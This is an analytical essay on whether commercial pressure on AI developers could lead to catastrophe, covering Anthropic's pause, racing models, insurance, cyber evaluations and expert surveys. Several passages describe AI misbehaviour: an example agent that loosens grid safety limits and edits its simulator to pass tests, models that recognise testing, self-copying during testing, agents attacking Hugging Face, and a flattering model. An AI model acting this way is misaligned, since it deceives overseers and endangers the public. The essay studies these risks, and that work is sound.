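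Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the delay is real. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception like that. Regular reports on how the company uses its computing power would be better evidence, and the check that Anthropic dropped in the autumn might have been a starting point.

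Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who had worked on the Replika question, called the first slowdowns in late summer a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's delay is neither predictable nor verifiable. The company dropped its duty to stop in February and delayed voluntarily in November, so its managers can also decide when the delay ends.

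### Investors and the board

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, had doubted that Amodei would let safety interfere with the share sale. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race. It was preparing to list its shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that Amodei was "*not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO*."

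The timing partly fits Karpf's suspicion. Amodei called for slower development in September, the company listed its shares in November, and he announced the pretraining delay only afterwards. However, he had already committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and the company had disclosed its accelerated research before the listing. No published evidence shows that Anthropic held back the announcement for the sake of the share sale.

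Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent, to $98.85, in early trading on news of the delay, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). A week earlier, they had dipped below the listing price of $83. Investors may have valued the caution, or thought that six weeks would hardly affect sales of the existing models. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a year's delay, especially given the size of Anthropic's spending commitments.

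Anthropic's structure allows its directors to put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to. The company is a public benefit corporation, and it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. But according to Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

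Karpf objects to the outside evaluators on similar grounds. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish criticism, but Anthropic decides what information METR sees and which parts of its evidence the public can read.

### Leaving or staying

Some employees decided they couldn't make these companies safe from inside. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was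 strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Resignations can draw public attention, as Coxon's did, and the company may lose skilled staff. People who leave also no longer depend on the company for their income. Amodei's story about recruits supports this argument, perhaps unintentionally, because if companies adopt a safety practice when candidates ask about it, they should also notice when people leave because there isn't one.

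Fear of extinction alone doesn't settle the choice. The same newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

A commenter on the LessWrong post, RogerDearnaley, sets out a case for continuing. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60 per cent chance if a less careful company does. If Anthropic alone stopped, the chance of a bad outcome would double from 20 to 40 per cent. This reasoning depends on other companies going just as fast without Anthropic. If competition from Anthropic makes them hurry, its stopping might raise the chance of a good outcome without Anthropic from 60 to, say, 85 per cent. Stopping would then be the better choice, but nobody has good estimates of these probabilities.

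An individual employee faces a different choice, because the company will carry on whether or not they stay. If someone who works on security or alignment leaves, the company might replace them with someone less careful, or not replace them at all. Employees can also pressure managers as a group. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a letter from staff at the frontier companies asking for the means to slow AI development. Its signatories include OpenAI's head of safety, Anthropic's chief executive and several Anthropic co-founders. Anthropic endorsed the letter and said in September that it would contribute to the effort.

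The letter shows that staff who stay can win their managers' public support, though Amodei's own views make it hard to say how much they changed the company's plans. Someone who joins to make a model safer also usually helps the company sell it, which is an easily overlooked drawback of staying. A useful test of the reorganisation is whether the 100 or so people whom Anthropic moved to safety work are still doing it after pretraining resumes.

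## Arguments that link commercial pressure to catastrophe

The products described so far have done serious harm, but none has caused a catastrophe. Researchers have given several reasons to think ordinary commercial decisions could lead to one. Each argument has multiple steps, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

### Racing and precautions

The best-known argument is that companies racing to build a very powerful AI skip precautions, because precautions take time and the first company to succeed would gain far more than the second. The winning company's AI may then be dangerous.

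*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a mathematical model. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so capability matters more than risk-taking when µ is large. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' "enmity", *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

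Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins, which has probability 1/*n*, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). If this value exceeds 1, they choose complete safety.

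The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A race to build AI is always safest when the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When capabilities are public, a team that is far ahead can be careful, but a team with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay in front. With five teams, the top two are usually close. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble by cutting precautions.

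Adding teams usually increases the risk, but not always. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The assumption that only the winner matters fits today's market poorly, because several companies sell models of similar quality and a company three months behind can still earn billions. It would fit better if AI that speeds up research let the leader pull far ahead.

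It is also hard to establish how often companies cut precautions to save time. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites press reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and notes that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. It also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. But developers sometimes choose caution, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed its next model.

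When Armstrong and colleagues modeled the race to build AI in 2013, they thought that teams effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies can now see roughly where they stand from public rankings, which makes the race more dangerous in the model. Secrecy isn't an obvious remedy, because companies are unlikely to agree to slow down together if they can't check on each other, and the model leaves out such agreements.

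The teams racing in the model could be companies, armies or charities. A company that cares only about its own money may have an enmity close to 1, because losing the whole market to a rival could bankrupt it, and it can't lose much more than that in a disaster.

### Harm greater than a company can pay for

Suppose a company worth $800 billion expects to gain $20 billion by releasing a new model, which has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The owners of a limited company can lose no more than the value of their shares. The company's expected loss is therefore 1 per cent of $800 billion, or $8 billion, so it releases the model. The expected loss to society is 1 per cent of $5 trillion, or $50 billion.

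The company would accept any risk below 2.5 per cent (20 ÷ 800). If the $20 billion is the whole benefit, society should accept only a risk below 0.4 per cent (20 ÷ 5,000). If users gained another $40 billion beyond what they paid, the release would be worth the 1 per cent risk for society as a whole, though the victims might disagree.

Stricter liability can't close this gap by itself, since a court can't collect $5 trillion from a company worth $800 billion. Insurance could, in principle, because the company pays before any disaster. If the law required coverage for the full amount and an insurer charged the expected loss, the premium would be $50 billion and the company would lose money on the release.

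Insurance could also make safety work profitable. Suppose $10 billion of such work would cut the risk to 0.1 per cent. An uninsured company would reduce its expected loss by only $7.2 billion, so it wouldn't do the work. An insured company would save $45 billion in premiums, so it would. After paying for the work and the remaining $5 billion premium, it would still gain $5 billion from the release.

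No insurer could write that policy. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to spare, and Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates that a single business can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. In the example, the premium for that much cover would be about $200 million, too little to change the company's decision. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

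Trout therefore puts more weight on an insurer's actions than on its premiums. He proposes that the law require a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, preferably one they own together. The insurer could inspect the developers, set conditions and pay for safety research, which developers underfund because its costs come early and rivals share the benefits. For disasters too large for any insurer to cover, the government could charge developers premiums based on risk, which would work like a tax. In the example, a $42 billion charge would make the company bear the whole expected loss.

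Some evidence from environmental law supports this approach. Trout cites studies showing that companies are less careful when bankruptcy limits what they would have to pay, and that compulsory insurance can improve results. But insurance can also make customers careless, and some insurers have underpriced their policies to win business or helped customers avoid liability through box-ticking. Insurance also doesn't cover a company's deliberate wrongdoing, and it couldn't compensate anybody for human extinction, though Trout expects that preventing smaller disasters would help prevent extinction too.

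### Dangerous skills that come with useful ones

Even a careful company could create a catastrophic risk by improving the skills its customers want:

1. Customers pay for models that write software and work for a long time without help.
2. Training that improves those skills also makes a model better at breaking into computers.
3. The company then owns a model that could do great damage, and usually sells access to it.
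4. Somebody gets around the safeguards, or the model attacks a target by itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, has good evidence that these skills are growing. It measures how far models can break into simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, it found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, which no earlier model had done, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

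By December, two models had solved a much harder range called Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network had stronger security and no planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest of 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

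The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows what the models can do without protection, so it can't be used to judge what a criminal could do with a ChatGPT account.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports clearer limits from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite".

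The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view, based on earlier testing, that attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, without developers training for them. That is plausible, since someone who can find and fix a security hole usually knows how an attacker could use it. But the range results don't show how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's ability came from general training and how much from work on security, which companies can also sell.

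OpenAI classes a cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level, and it strengthened its safeguards. The AI Security Institute thinks its results support the "Critical" rating.

The safeguards help but aren't complete. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where people try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 59 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also restricts and monitors accounts it considers risky.

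A company can sell a model with a dangerous skill fairly safely if its safeguards improve as fast as the skill does. It can't easily remove the skill without making the model worse at programming. Security teams also benefit if they use the models to find security holes before attackers do. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences.

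The last step, from a break-in to a catastrophe, has the least support. Taking over one company's network is a serious crime, but it wouldn't cause mass death. The damage would be far greater if an attack shut down a power grid or spread through software that millions of organisations use, but a simulated office network can't show how likely either is.

### Very capable systems with fixed goals

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine a danger that can arise without an attacker. In their terms, an objective is consequentialist if it rewards outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. Training a model to imitate people instead rewards the actions themselves. Rewarding outcomes is attractive because a company can, for example, reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

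One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then changes the simulator to keep passing the tests. The outage count falls while the risk of a huge blackout rises. The designers could forbid this trick, but they couldn't list every other one in advance.

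The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an AI that acts without any knowledge of the world or of people's wishes, which is useless but leaves things roughly as they were. The second is an extremely capable AI that pursues an arbitrary goal, which might rearrange the world into something worthless to people. A catastrophe is any result below a chosen threshold between the two. Under this definition, the danger comes from an AI's competence, because an AI that acts at random stays above the threshold.

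The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information, *I*, that a reward must contain about what people really want if a very capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

*I* ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one exact outcome. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The 1/*p* appears because the agent needs a list of alternative safe outcomes. If each one is possible only one time in a thousand, the list needs about a thousand.

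Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the value for an arbitrary goal, including an allowance for its variation, is 0.001. *D* is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the reward must contain at least 4 billion bits about people's preferences. A person's choice between two replies provides at most one bit, so the company would need at least 4 billion choices. ChatGPT has collected millions of such choices a day. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be much larger, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, because they think safe outcomes are vastly rarer than in this example.

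The theorem relies on strong conditions. The agent must know its environment and maximise its reward perfectly, and the designers must fix the reward in advance. What people value must be unrelated to what is possible, and knowing the value of one outcome must not help predict the value of another.

The last condition is unrealistic, because someone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that a similar one is bad too. A second theorem therefore groups similar outcomes. The researchers argue that grouping hardly reduces the requirement, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. A capable agent could nearly always achieve some outcome in a broad group such as "the grid keeps running", so the multiplier 1/*p* would be close to 1 and the argument would be much weaker.

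Today's products don't meet all the conditions either. Developers usually stop training early and release a model whose weights no longer change. Marklund and colleagues point out that this model isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, though it might behave as if it were. They leave open whether such a model would be safe and whether developers could avoid the problem by continually updating the objective.

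A third theorem shows that even a reward with little information can produce better results than doing nothing if developers limit how hard the agent pursues it. In the invented tutoring example, the star ratings improved teaching until training went too far. But limits also reduce what the product can do, so a company that is losing customers has a reason to relax them. The paper doesn't examine whether companies would do this, and nobody knows how far today's systems are from the point where further training becomes harmful.

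### Why markets might prevent a catastrophe

An unsafe AI is usually also a bad product. Businesses want an agent that follows instructions, protects their data and doesn't invent facts. Trout, who favours compulsory insurance, largely agrees. He thinks unreliability has kept language models out of some high-stakes work, such as core financial operations, and that solving this would give a company a substantial advantage. Economic models he reviews suggest that competition can partly or wholly replace liability when buyers can see a product's risks. Companies with similar products may even overspend on safety to win each other's customers.

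Companies can also lose their reputations quickly. OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model flatter users within days of the first complaints. A major AI disaster would also hurt competitors of the company responsible, much as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 damaged the whole nuclear power industry. Developers therefore have a shared interest in preventing one, though each would prefer the others to pay for it.

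In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A system would have to work reliably in less important jobs before anyone put it in charge of something critical, so an agent that hid outages on a test network would not get to run the grid. Companies and regulators would also have time to learn from smaller accidents.

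Profit may not be the main cause of the race. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because the industry's leaders seem to believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI will decide humanity's future. Governments that want a military advantage could race without any customers. If beliefs and national rivalry matter most, removing the profit motive would not end the race. It could even make the race worse, since companies can license each other's technology or merge, which hostile states rarely do.

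The argument that markets reward safety is convincing for frequent failures that customers notice, but much weaker for rare disasters that mostly harm other people. A precaution against an event that may never happen doesn't reliably win customers, and a start-up under pressure to increase revenue may not be able to wait for the benefit. Grok's downloads rose during its image scandal, in which most of the victims were the people in the photographs rather than Grok's users.

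Slow adoption by customers also provides little protection from a system that its developer uses before they do. In 2025, Trout gave the example of a model that copies itself to other computers and commits major cybercrimes while still in testing. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face was less serious, but it didn't depend on customers trusting a product either. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, so a company can learn from such an incident if the first one is survivable.

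The argument that beliefs and rivalry drive the AI race is harder to answer, but commerce still matters. Leaders who believe they must win need investors to pay for their computers, and those investors expect revenue. Commercial success can therefore speed up a race that began for other reasons.

### What experts think

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks from AI would cause a catastrophe within five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts considered one future with no additional measures against AI risks and another with practical, cost-effective ones.

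| Risk | No additional measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" meant a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems, so the estimate covers more than commercial competition. The experts thought practical measures would reduce this risk by more than half, a larger proportional drop than for the other three risks. This suggests they regard the race as dangerous but manageable. However, they may have had different measures in mind.

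The percentages are high partly because Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, comparable damage to society, or a loss of more than $100 billion. A severe computer failure could cost that much without killing anyone. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, gave estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The risks in the table also overlap, so their percentages can't be added up.

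The same experts thought that users and the public were most vulnerable to AI risks, and that developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with them. This agrees with the externality argument but doesn't independently confirm it, since many of the experts probably knew the argument already and Trout co-wrote the study.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) brings together people who disagree about these questions, including Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

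Some evidence supports the hope that companies will adapt. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several also added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But most of these measures were voluntary, and the companies still released the models. Testing before release has also become less reliable because models more often recognise that they are being tested, which makes it harder for customers to identify and choose safer models.

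The lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence that the market has produced adequate safeguards, because models with limited abilities would have been fairly safe without them.
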